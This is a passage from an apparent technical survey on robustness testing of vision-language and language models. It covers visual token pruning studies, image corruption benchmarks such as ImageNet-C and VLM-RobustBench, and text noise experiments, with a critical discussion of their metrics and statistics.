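When accuracy falls after pruning, the pruning rule may have kept the wrong tokens. *How Much Can We Prune?* (Cho, Borse and colleagues, 2026) measured this by searching for better sets of tokens. For each image, another AI model wrote about 34 questions with answers. The search started with no visual tokens and repeatedly added the one that most increased the probability of the answers to a random fifth of those questions. Each image took about half an hour on a powerful graphics processor, so the method is practical only for experiments.

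The researchers then tested the selected tokens on separate benchmark questions. On a set of 180 images, the search kept 20% of the tokens and retained 96.2% of the model's full performance, compared with 83.5% for the best existing rule. Some of the generated questions resembled the test questions, and without them the search retained 91.4%. Some of that drop may be chance, since runs with different random seeds varied by about four points. Much of the loss under existing rules therefore came from poor selection. Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in two families of models.

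More searching did not always help. When every step used all the generated questions, the selected tokens retained only 75.6% of full performance. Cho and colleagues suggest that the search overfitted to those questions. Even a compute-intensive search therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do with a given number of tokens.

### Unstable rankings and different token sets

Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Text Matters* that attention in the early layers is a poor guide to which tokens are important. They divided each image into eight regions, hid one region at a time from the whole language model, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. They then checked whether the regions with the largest effects also received the most attention from the text. As a control, they used attention from a different question about the same image. Attention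 from the original question identified the regions important to that question only weakly in the early layers, but much better in the middle ones.

The layer used to select tokens also affected how well pruned models performed. Selecting tokens by the text's attention a quarter of the way through the network retained 84.9% of full performance on average, compared with 92.8% halfway through. Both methods removed 80% of the tokens and used the same amount of processing.

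Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and averaging across them causes a further problem. *HAP* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that some heads attend to the same few places whatever the question, and others spread their attention almost evenly. Choosing tokens by the average of all heads gave worse results than using the best single head. Part of that gap is to be expected, because the best of many heads will look good partly by luck.

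Rankings also shift when nothing relevant has changed. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (Song, Ham and colleagues, 2026) changed the colour of an image's padding, added mild noise or rescaled the picture, and each change clearly altered which tokens received the most attention. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues, 2026) measured how mild noise affected the 15 top-ranked of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens. Only 13% stayed in the top 15, and the original 15 moved an average of 288 places, compared with about 280 for a random reshuffle.

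Accuracy hardly changed because, according to Rossigneux and colleagues, many patches were redundant and similar ones replaced those that were lost. A tester who checked only accuracy would miss the instability. Checking only the ranking would lead them to conclude that the model had started using different evidence.

Rules that select different tokens can also score about equally well. Song and colleagues compared an attention rule with a diversity rule on LLaVA-1.5, with each rule selecting 64 tokens. On four benchmarks, the intersection over union of the two selections (the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one) was between 0.18 and 0.26. At 0.18, the rules share about 20 of their 64 tokens, while two random selections would share about 7. Accuracy differed between the two rules by at most 3.1 points.

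A model can score about the same on average with either selection but answer different questions correctly. Song and colleagues compared a diversity version and an attention version of their method on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Only the diversity version was right on 8.1% of the questions, and only the attention version was right on another 5.3%. The two versions therefore differed in correctness on 13.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for two runs of the attention version with different disturbances. The tokens that survive pruning are thus enough for many answers, but they aren't the only set that the model can use.

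### Tokens with little meaning of their own

Kim and colleagues examined whether meaningless tokens are safe to remove. They used an earlier method that compares visual tokens with the language model's representations of words and sorts the tokens into three main groups. Alive tokens carry content specific to the image. Sink tokens have unusually large internal values and often attract attention whatever the picture shows. The many dead tokens are nearly the same in every image and resemble no particular word.

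They ran three pruning rules on LLaVA-1.5, keeping half of the tokens and protecting one group of tokens at a time from removal. The table gives the average relative change over ten benchmarks.

| Protected group | FastV | DART | DivPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | +1.14% | +1.26% | +1.25% |
| Dead | +0.09% | −0.10% | +0.93% |

Protecting alive tokens helped with every rule, as expected. Protecting dead tokens helped noticeably only with DivPrune, which otherwise removes many of them. Each dead token receives little attention, but there are so many that their combined attention is comparable to that of the alive tokens. Removing most of them may therefore change how the remaining tokens interact. Kim and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove dead tokens contain useful visual information or have a causal role.

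The gains are also small. The MMBench scores move in steps of 0.76 points, which suggests about 132 questions, so a 1% gain would be only one more correct answer. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen tokens would be another control, because any protection that weakens a poor pruning rule might help.

In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2026) recommend removing visual tokens that lie far from the language model's representations, which may include many dead ones. They report that this reduces hallucinations and makes the model harder to manipulate into giving unsafe answers. A token can help on ordinary questions and still make the model less reliable in other ways.

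### Charts, captions and exam questions

The number of tokens a model can lose depends heavily on the task. Kang and colleagues removed 80% of the visual tokens from Qwen3-VL-4B with each of six methods. Five were existing methods, and the sixth was their own, which makes its final selection of tokens halfway through the network.

| Task | All tokens | Five existing methods | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
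| Reading charts (ChartQA) | 82.9 | 28.7–63.2 | 71.2 |
| Reading infographics (InfoVQA) | 77.4 | 30.6–43.7 | 53.7 |
| Describing photographs (NoCaps) | 66.5 | 59.0–66.6 | 66.6 |
| Academic questions with images (MMMU) | 46.2 | 42.4–44.1 | 45.1 |

The answer to a question about a chart may depend on one small number, whereas many patches can support a general description of an image. *S²Prune* (2026) reports the same contrast. When FastV cut LLaVA-OneVision-7B's image tokens from 729 to 80, the model's MMMU score fell only from 45.3 to 43.7, but its score on OCRBench, a test of reading text, fell from 49.7 to 13.0.

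A small fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that the remaining tokens contain enough of the picture. Wu and colleagues used FastV to reduce LLaVA-1.5 to an average of 64 tokens. Its accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 69.5% to 68.2%, but its score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture, fell from 85.9 to 23.0. The pruned model had clearly lost a lot of visual information. Its ScienceQA accuracy probably held up because many of the questions can be answered from the text alone.

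### Pruned models on noisy images

Rossigneux and colleagues added noise to images, then pruned all but the tokens that received the most attention in the vision encoder. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's scores out of 100 on MM-VET, a test with free-form answers that another AI model grades.

| Noise level | 16 tokens | 50 tokens | 144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 29.0 | 32.2 |
| 0.1 | 21.8 | 31.0 | 32.9 |
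| 1.0 | 19.9 | 22.1 | 24.2 |
| 3.0 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 15.8 |

Increasing the tokens from 16 to 144 added 11.1 points on clean images but only 2.6 under the heaviest noise, probably because the additional tokens were damaged too. The model with 16 tokens kept 63% of its clean score under that noise, compared with 49% for the model with 144. By that ratio the model with 16 tokens looks more robust, even though it scored lower at every noise level. Mild noise appeared to improve all three scores, most likely by chance, so differences of a point or two in this table mean little.

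Noise can lower accuracy by damaging the tokens or by making the pruning rule keep worse ones. A tester can separate these effects by selecting tokens on the clean image and keeping the tokens at the same positions in the noisy one. If accuracy recovers, the noise was mainly disrupting the selection.

### When pruning changes nothing

Suppose a model's accuracy stays the same after the tester removes 80% of its visual tokens at a late layer. This could happen for at least four reasons, and each would lead to a different result in a further test.

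| Possible reason | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark needs little vision | Remove every visual token before the first layer | Accuracy barely falls |
| The content had already moved to other tokens | Remove the same 80% before the first layer | Accuracy falls, although late removal did no harm |
| The removed tokens were redundant | Before the first layer, keep only the 80% and remove the other 20% | Accuracy stays high |
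| The removed tokens were irrelevant | Before the first layer, keep only the 80% and remove the other 20% | Accuracy falls to its level with no visual tokens |

The test with no visual tokens should come first, because if accuracy barely falls there, the other tests have almost nothing to measure.

The reasons can also combine. Suppose accuracy is 80% with all tokens, 79% after the late pruning and 45% with no visual tokens, so the image adds 35 points. Suppose also that removing the same 80% of visual tokens before the first layer lowers accuracy to 62%. The model had therefore used content from those tokens before the tester removed them at the late layer.

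Now suppose that keeping only the 80% gives 76%. The smaller part of the image adds 17 points to the score without an image, and the larger part adds 31. These gains total 48 points, more than the 35 that the whole image adds, which suggests that either part is enough for some of the questions. The model in this example benefits from both redundancy and the earlier transfer of information, but the late pruning test would not have revealed either one.

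## Corrupting images at graded severity

Fog and camera shake reduce the detail in a photograph without removing any part of it. A corruption benchmark simulates such faults in software, so that testers can damage the same pictures by known amounts and compare how well different networks perform on them. Its designer has to choose the types of damage, a severity schedule that sets the strength of each level, a way of giving every network the same damaged pictures, and a score that summarises the results.

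### ImageNet-C and its scores

Most later benchmarks follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. They applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image.

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
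| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type of corruption imitates a fault that occurs in practice. Gaussian noise can appear in poor light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur appears when a camera moves rapidly towards an object. Real faults of the same severity also differ from one another, so the software generates a new fog cloud for each picture.

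Researchers can download the corrupted images instead of reproducing the random damage themselves. The images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "Gaussian noise" picture also contains slight compression damage. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that different papers have used slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C procedure, so a small gap between two published scores may come from the image files rather than the networks.

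Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training on the 15 test corruptions, because a good score would then show only that the network had learned those corruptions. They supply four others for use during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the main score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Let E(c, s) be the network's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and A(c, s) the error rate of AlexNet. The corruption error is

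CE(c) = Σ E(c, s) / Σ A(c, s)

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, usually given as a percentage. The relative version first subtracts the errors each network makes on clean pictures:

relative CE(c) = Σ [E(c, s) − E(clean)] / Σ [A(c, s) − A(clean)]

The two scores can point in opposite directions. The table compares AlexNet with ResNet-50 under JPEG compression, averaged over the five severities.

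| | Clean error | Error under JPEG compression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 60.7% | 17.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 46.7% | 22.8 |

The corruption error of ResNet-50 is 46.7/60.7, or 77%, so it makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on compressed pictures. Its relative corruption error is 22.8/17.2, or about 133% (the published value, from unrounded figures, is 132%), so compression raises its error rate by more than it raises AlexNet's. Over all 15 types, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from better overall accuracy, with almost no gain in robustness. Some other designs did better. ResNeXt-50's clean error of 22.9% is close to ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 68.2% and its relative mCE is 88.6%.

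Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives more weight to the corruptions that AlexNet handled well. AlexNet's error is 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise, so cutting a new network's error by 10 points lowers its corruption error by 18 points for brightness but only 11 for impulse noise. The relative version is far more uneven, because AlexNet's error rose by only 13.0 points under brightness changes and by 48.8 under impulse noise. The same 10-point improvement therefore lowers the relative score by 77 points for brightness and 20 for impulse noise. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* reports the plain average error next to the mCE, which makes it easy to check whether the weighting determines which network scores better.

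A network's predictions can also be erratic when an image changes too little to be graded by severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second dataset, ImageNet-P, from sequences of more than 30 frames, each slightly different from the last. When they gradually rescaled the picture, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

### Equal areas can hide different amounts of information

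Some benchmarks also cover part of the picture, usually with a block in the centre, blocks in random places, or a grid. These are forms of structured degradation, or patterned damage. The share of the picture covered is a simple measure of severity, but it may be misleading.

Suppose a 100-by-100-pixel picture has a 30-by-30-pixel road sign in the middle. A central block of the same size covers 9% of the picture and hides the whole sign. If the tester covers 9% of the pixels at random, about 819 of the sign's 900 pixels remain visible, and the network can probably still recognize it. A block in a random place will usually miss most of the sign, but over many pictures it will sometimes hide everything that matters. A thin grid leaves part of every object visible, although its lines may run through small print. In Song and colleagues' retraining experiment, removing a rectangle reduced accuracy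 far more than removing the same number of scattered pixels.

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a central block is more likely to hide it than a randomly placed one. Comparing mask patterns requires covering the same area with each and recording how much of the relevant object each mask hid.

Blur removes fine detail, called high-frequency content, and leaves broad shapes, without covering any part of the image. Suppose a blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour. In a row of pixels with the values 0, 100, 0, 100 and so on, every value becomes 50 and the stripes vanish. In the row 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, the same blur changes only one value, at the edge. A mild blur can therefore erase a label on a chart but hardly affect a picture of a bus.

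How much detail survives also depends on how a model prepares its input. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that models that cut images into tiles at several scales, such as Qwen2.5-VL, may partly compensate for blur, while fixed-resolution encoders may lose fine detail more easily. The paper presents this as a hypothesis because its models also differ in size and numerical precision.

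### 133 kinds of damage to vision-language models

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied a much longer list of corruptions to vision-language models. They used 42 types at three severities each and seven that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The list includes noise, blur, weather, compression, geometric distortion, masks, colour changes, resolution changes, and additions such as watermarks.

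Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models come from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Two are reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, which the paper reports separately, so the averages below cover the other nine. The test set has 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has academic questions with ten answer options. Each model gave about 189,000 answers, including those for clean pictures and for questions without pictures.

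The random seed depends only on the question number, so every model receives the same noise or covered area. The questions and answer options never change.

Mild glass blur lowered accuracy on MMBench by an average of 8.1 points across the nine models, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6. An appendix gives a drop of 4.0 points under strong darkening for the three Qwen3-VL models, which is hard to reconcile with the nine-model average of 1.6 but is still well below 8.1. The largest losses came from strong "upsampling", which lowered every model's accuracy by 26 to 34 points, and from elastic distortion. The table shows average drops on MMBench for the three ordinary Qwen3-VL models.

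| Corruption | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Saxena and colleagues infer that how damaged a picture looks is a poor guide to how difficult it is for these models, and that the models are fragile when damage disturbs its spatial arrangement. Strong darkening, for example, multiplies every pixel value by 0.1, so 200 becomes 20 and the picture looks almost black. Multiplying by ten restores most of the picture, though only about 26 of the 256 brightness levels remain. Glass blur rearranges nearby pixels, which simple rescaling can't undo.

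"Mild" and "strong" have no common scale across corruption types, because the designers set each type's schedule separately. The difference between glass blur and darkness therefore partly reflects how their levels were set. Across all types combined, large drops do become more common at higher severity levels. On MMBench, drops of more than 10 points occurred in 2 of 378 combinations of model and corruption at the mild level, 9 at the medium level and 38 at the strong level.

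Saxena and colleagues suggest that the spatial fragility arises because distortion inside a patch makes it unlike the patches the vision encoder learned from. They did not test this, and some of the large drops may have simpler explanations. For upsampling, the parameter list gives only an enlargement factor of 1.5, 3 or 6. If the software also crops the enlarged picture back to its original size, a factor of 6 leaves 1/36 of the scene, and the main cause of the drop would be missing content rather than resampling. If it doesn't crop, no content is lost and a 34-point drop is much more surprising. Anyone repeating the experiment should look at the altered pictures before interpreting the drop.

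Other corruptions can change the correct answer. If a question asks for the colour of a car, a model that correctly describes a colour-inverted picture gets it wrong. Mirroring a picture swaps left and right in questions about position. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting colours by 10.1 and mirroring by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues call the first two results catastrophic failures under trivial changes, but part of the losses comes from answer keys that no longer fit the pictures. Inverting colours lowered scores by only 1.4 points on MMMU-Pro, where fewer answers depend on colour.

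### When stronger damage does less harm

Glass blur causes smaller drops in performance as its severity rises, in both the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families, possibly because the severity schedule changes only the amount of smoothing. The mild level leaves the scrambled edges sharp, and the heavier smoothing at stronger levels may partly hide the scrambling.

Saxena and colleagues counted how often such reversals occur by checking whether the drop became smaller from one severity to the next for each combination of model and corruption. This happened at least once in 30.2% of the combinations on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. If the three drops came in random order, the figure would be 83%, since only one of the six possible orders rises throughout.

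Many of these reversals probably mean little. At the mild level, 304 of the 378 drops on MMBench were no larger than one point, or about nine questions, and differences between numbers this small can easily arise by chance. Saxena and colleagues argue that the fixed seeds rule out sampling variance, so the reversals must reflect true model behaviour. But fixed seeds only ensure that a second run gives the same result, and a reversal might not survive a different draw of noise or a different set of questions.

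### What the masks did

The occlusion results are less complete, because Saxena and colleagues report the drop for an individual mask only when it is among a model's five most harmful corruptions at that severity. On MMBench, the strong central mask lowered Molmo2-4B's score by 9.0 points and the scores of two Qwen3-VL models by between 5 and 7. The mild grid lowered InternVL3.5-8B's score by 2.8 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 2.3, while mild random masks lowered two models' scores by 1.2 points each. On MMMU-Pro, the strong grid lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's score by 7.4 points.

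These numbers can't rank the mask patterns, because a mask missing from a list may still have done considerable harm. For InternVL3.5-4B at the strong level, the fifth-worst corruption lowered the score by 12.7 points, so a mask that lowered it by 12 would not be listed. The severity scales of the three masks also use different units. At the strong level, random masks cover 25% of the picture, the grid has a density setting of 0.3, and the central mask has a ratio of 0.5, which would mean half of the picture if it refers to area but a quarter if it refers to width and height.

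Saxena and colleagues also report a mean corruption error (mCE) for all three masks together. On MMBench they use Gemma 3 as the reference instead of AlexNet, because Gemma 3 had the lowest clean accuracy. Most corruptions had little effect, so mCE largely repeats the ranking on clean pictures. Molmo2-4B has a clean error of 11.5%, which is 78% of Gemma's 14.7%, and its overall mCE is 79.2%. Its mCE for masks is higher, at 85.6%, which suggests that it handles masks worse than other corruptions. Qwen3-VL-30B's clean error is 63% of Gemma's, its overall mCE is 62.9% and its mCE for masks is 64.5%, so masks were hardly a special problem for it.

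### Visual Gain and relative corruption error

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how much the picture helped in the first place. Saxena and colleagues therefore ran every model without the pictures as well, and defined

Visual Gain = accuracy on clean pictures − accuracy without pictures

relative corruption error = drop in accuracy / Visual Gain

Despite its name, this measure differs from Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative corruption error because it has no reference network. A value of 100% means that the model scores no better with the corrupted image than with no image. Visual Gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where models can get more of their correct answers without the image, possibly through shortcuts.

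The table works through the most harmful setting for two models.

| | Qwen3-VL-8B on MMBench | Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.2 | 31.5 |
| Accuracy without pictures | 42.0 | 24.4 |
| Visual Gain | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| Accuracy in the worst setting | 60.0 | 24.1 |
| Drop in the worst setting | 30.2 | 7.4 |
| Relative corruption error | 63% | 104% |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost about two thirds of the benefit of having a picture. Two corruptions, which Saxena and colleagues call "truly adversarial", appear to have made Qwen3-VL-4B perform slightly worse than it did with no picture. But the difference is between 24.4% and 24.1%, which is only one or two of the 532 questions.

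The sample may be even smaller than 532 questions. No whole number of correct answers out of 532 rounds to 31.5%, but 102 out of 324 does, and the other MMMU-Pro accuracies on clean images also fit 324. If the scores come from 324 questions, the model answered 79 correctly without pictures and 78 with the most heavily damaged ones.

The relative corruption error is much more uncertain when the Visual Gain it is divided by is small. Suppose that having the picture changes whether Qwen3-VL-4B is right on 30% of the 532 questions. By the paired formula, the 95% interval for its Visual Gain is then about 2.5 to 11.7 points. With the drop held at 7.4 points, the relative corruption error could be anywhere from 63% to nearly 300%. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MMBench, even if the picture changes the result on 55% of the questions, the interval for Visual Gain is about 44.5 to 51.9 points, and the relative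 error stays between 58% and 68%. The drop is also uncertain, and the largest of 133 drops is partly due to chance.

Averages over all 133 settings have the same weakness. The mean relative corruption error of Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro was −6.8%, meaning that corruption improved its accuracy on average. Saxena and colleagues take this to confirm that the model makes little use of the images. The absolute improvement is 6.8% of 7.1 points, or about half a point. All 133 comparisons share one clean run, so if the model scored slightly low by chance on that run, nearly every corruption would appear to help a little.

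A model that gains little accuracy from pictures has little to lose when they are damaged. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% on clean MMMU-Pro pictures and lost 9.0 points in its worst setting, while the reasoning version scored 50.0% and lost 23.1 points. The weaker model looks more robust if we compare only the drops. Testers should report the accuracies on clean, damaged and missing pictures alongside any ratio, and should avoid the ratio where the interval for Visual Gain comes close to zero.

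### Choosing questions that respond to corruption

Many benchmark questions are of little use for measuring robustness because models' answers never change when the image is corrupted. Sui and colleagues removed such questions when they built Bench-C, the set of 849 questions on which 13 models lost an average of 7.2 points. They started with 4,000 questions from six benchmarks and applied 19 corruptions at five severities. Three small models, MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B, answered the corrupted versions. None of the three is among the 13 models tested later.

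For each corruption, they measured how much a small model's answer varied over the five severities. If a question has K options and the share of the five answers that went to option k is π(k), the score is

K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σ π(k)²]

Suppose a question has four options, and a model answers A, A, A, B, B as the severity rises. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is 4/3 × (1 − 0.52) = 0.64. Five identical answers score 0. The formula leaves out the clean answer, so a question that a model gets right on the clean picture but wrong in the same way at all five severities also scores 0, lower than a question whose answers vary between severities.

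Sui and colleagues required some variation from each of the three models, which left 1,750 questions. They then added a score for how much each question and picture differed from those already chosen, and kept the 849 questions with above-average totals. The choice of small models had some influence, since repeating the whole selection without one of them retained between 641 and 690 of the 849.

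How much this selection raises the measured effect of corruption depends on how corruption affects the questions it left out. On the 849 chosen questions, corruption changed correctness in 16.9% of the comparisons. If correctness never changed on the other 3,151, the rate for the whole pool would be 3.6%. If it changed half as often as on the chosen ones, the rate would be about 10%. The average drop of 7.2 points would shrink to 1.5 if the other questions showed no drop. Sui and colleagues say that Bench-C does not estimate how common failures are in ordinary use.

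The selection also raised the share of questions about web pages, maps and charts, which depend on small print and fine lines, and lowered the share about driving and the general content of a scene. As a result, Bench-C probably makes blur look more important than a general set would.

As severity rose, corruption corrected more of the originally wrong answers, because an unstable answer can become right by chance. The losses on originally right answers also grew, and they were larger than these gains. Corruption spoiled 23.2% of the answers that were right on clean images and corrected 10.0% of those that were wrong. Sui and colleagues interpret many of the corrections as instability rather than real improvement.

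Their Robustness Alignment Score measures changes that accuracy misses by comparing a model's confidence with its correctness. The mismatch is the distance between the probability of the chosen option and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the mismatch grows from 0.10 to 0.40, although accuracy is unchanged. The score is minus the change in mismatch, here −0.30, with an extra penalty if the model becomes more certain as the mismatch grows, or less certain as it shrinks. The average score was −0.709 when a right answer became wrong and −0.019 when it stayed right, so there was some damage that accuracy missed, but it was slight on average.

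Bench-C needs few questions to find differences between models, which is useful as long as readers don't take those differences as typical. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy, 66.7%, and the largest drop, 11.5 points. Falcon2 started at 44.1% and dropped 4.0 points. These drops are 17% of the clean score for Qwen2.5-VL and 9% for Falcon2. If every question had four options, guessing would give 25%, and the drops would be 28% and 21% of the accuracy above guessing. Much of Falcon2's apparent advantage comes from its lower clean accuracy, as with the models on MMMU-Pro.

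### Setting and checking severity

Severity has to be set relative to the size of the picture that the network receives. The strong Gaussian blur in VLM-RobustBench has a radius of 2.5 pixels, which is considerable on a picture 336 pixels wide. If the blur is applied to a photograph 2,000 pixels wide that the software then shrinks to 336, its radius falls to only 0.4 pixels. A tester studying the network should therefore resize the picture before corrupting it, but one imitating a faulty camera should corrupt it first, because that is the order in real use. Hendrycks and Dietterich made separate editions of ImageNet-C for networks with different input sizes.

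The strongest level of corruption should usually leave the question answerable. The tester can check this by showing people a sample of the corrupted images and recording their accuracy at each level. If people also fail, the model's drop in accuracy is partly due to the loss of information that nobody could recover, so it provides little evidence of fragility. Such images may still be the right test for a system that must recognise unusable ones. People will also notice when a flip or colour change has made the answer key wrong.

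Human accuracy can also put different types of corruption on a common scale. If people answer 98% of questions correctly on clean images, the tester could set the medium level of each corruption to the strength at which they answer 90% correctly. If a model then loses 15 points of accuracy under medium glass blur and 3 under medium darkness, the difference reflects the model better than it would if the medium levels had been set arbitrarily.

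Before trusting the order of the severity levels, the tester should repeat the corruptions that involve randomness with several seeds and average the results for each question. A reversal in that order is worth investigating if the paired interval for the difference between the two levels excludes zero. The cause may be a flaw in the schedule, as is possibly the case with the glass blur settings, rather than something about the model. For masks, the schedule should give the covered area in the same unit for every pattern.

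An overall average depends on which corruptions are included as well as on their severity levels. VLM-RobustBench has ten types of colour change and three masks, so an average with equal weight for each type counts colour more than three times as heavily as occlusion. Averaging within each category first gives the categories equal weight. If the tester knows how often each fault occurs in a particular use, weighting by those frequencies is better and matches Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness. Real faults may still differ from simulated ones, although Hendrycks (2021) found that networks ranked similarly on simulated blur and on real blurry photographs.

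## Corrupting the text given to language models

People give language models text with errors from typing, scanning and speech transcription, so testers add similar errors to clean prompts and measure how much worse the answers become. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) traces such tests back to Belinkov and Bisk, who showed in 2018 that typing errors could lower the scores of translation systems by tens of points.

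### Kinds of damage and their rates

The table shows seven alterations of an invented sentence, "The doctor saw two patients". The rates for deleted words and shuffled order come from *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026), and the others from *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026).

| Alteration | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
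| Typing error | The doctpr saw two patients | 5% of characters |
| Scanning error | The doct0r saw two patients | 5% of characters |
| Letter case | The docTor saw two patients | 10% of characters |
| Spacing | The doc tor saw two patients | 10% of characters |
| Sound-alike word | The doctor saw too patients | 20%, 40% or 50% of words |
| Deleted word | The doctor saw patients | 10%, 20% or 30% of words |
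| Shuffled order | The saw doctor two patients | 10%, 20% or 30%, over short distances |

An error rate set per character damages a much larger share of the words than the same rate set per token. If each character has a 5% chance of an error, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one, and a ten-letter word has a 40% chance. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) sets the rate per token and changes one letter in each selected token.

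### One wrong letter, several wrong tokens

A tokenizer divides text into tokens. Suppose it has a single token for each of the five words in "The doctor saw two patients" but none for the misspelling "doctpr", which it might split into "doct", "p" and "r". The misspelling changes one of the sentence's 27 characters, or 4%, but lengthens the sequence from five tokens to seven. Turning the old sequence into the new one takes three edits (one replacement and two insertions), whereas deleting "doctor" takes only one.

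Real tokenizers behave similarly. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a spacing error in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("number of days") causes the Llama 3.2 tokenizer to divide it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı".

Tao and colleagues measured the effect on five tokenizers by dividing the number of token edits by the length of the clean sequence. In the invented example, this gives 0.6 for the typing error and 0.2 for the deleted word. In real text, replacing 10% of the characters gave 0.66 to 0.86, while deleting 10% of the words gave 0.09 to 0.11.

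The same corruption rate can have very different effects depending on whether it is applied to characters or tokens. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) damaged 300 passages and compared how GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continued the clean and damaged versions. They measured output divergence as the number of edits needed to turn one continuation into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Divergence was 0.54 when they replaced 5% of the characters and 0.18 when they replaced 5% of the tokens.

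Their other output measure, negative log-likelihood, is harder to interpret. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. It reached 10.2 with half of the tokens replaced at random, close to the 10.8 that a model would score by guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. With damaged characters, it fell from 7.2 at a rate of 30% to 6.7 at 50%, although a lower score normally means better prediction. If the average includes the damaged tokens, as the formula suggests, the score partly measures how unpredictable the noise is. It may then have fallen because heavily damaged words break up into single characters, and there are far fewer of those to choose from.

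Two alterations that change the same number of tokens can affect a model differently. Tao and colleagues found that at equal token-edit distance, a word edit moved a model's representation of the text about three times as far as a character edit. Studies should therefore report the corruption rate in its original unit, the share of words affected, and the token-edit distance.

The choice of tokenizer also affects which model appears more robust. Tao and colleagues tested nine models that turn sentences into lists of numbers for comparing meanings. The models kept 87–89% of their score on clean text when 10% of the words were deleted, but only 51–63% when 10% of the characters were replaced. In a separate experiment, a model that processes single characters kept 70% under character noise, compared with 49–55% for three models with ordinary tokenizers and the same final training.

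*TokSuite* isolates the tokenizer more strictly. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models with the same architecture, starting values and mix of training data, but different tokenizers. Noise in English questions lowered the models' accuracy by 10% to 19% of its clean value, with an average of 15%. The model that processes single bytes lost 14%, so small units gave little protection in English. However, this model also saw much less text in training, because every model trained on the same number of tokens. In the other four languages, the average loss was 21%, and the byte model lost 18%.

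### Checking that the answer survives

Corrupting a text can change its meaning or make it unclear. If "The doctor saw two patients" becomes "The doctor saw too patients", the sentence no longer clearly states how many patients there were, so a wrong number would not be evidence of a weakness in the model. Shuffling can turn "dog bites man" into "man bites dog", and a typing error in a number can change the correct answer to a problem.

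Altıntaş and colleagues had native speakers write the altered questions by hand, using errors that people make in each language. They started with simple questions that most of their models answered correctly, such as one about the capital of France. This gives good control over meaning, but the general part of the benchmark has only 40 basic questions per language.

Corrupting text automatically allows much larger tests, but the corruption has to be restricted. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* adds typing errors only to the wording of the problem, leaving the instructions and answer markers intact. It also changes only letters, so numbers stay the same. Yadav and colleagues corrupted the whole prompt, including the instructions and any answer options. A wrong answer in their tests may therefore result from errors in the question or from errors in the instruction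 to reply with a single letter.

A tester can check a set of altered questions as follows:

1. Protect numbers, names, units, negations and the labels of answer options.
2. Show a sample of the altered questions to people who have not seen the originals, and ask them to answer.
3. Remove any question for which they no longer give the original answer, from both the clean set and the damaged set.
4. Report how many questions this removed at each rate.

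Some tests must corrupt the text so heavily that it loses its meaning, for example to find out whether a model asks for clarification. These tests need a new answer key, because a model that still gives the original answer should be marked wrong.

### Diffusion models and left-to-right models

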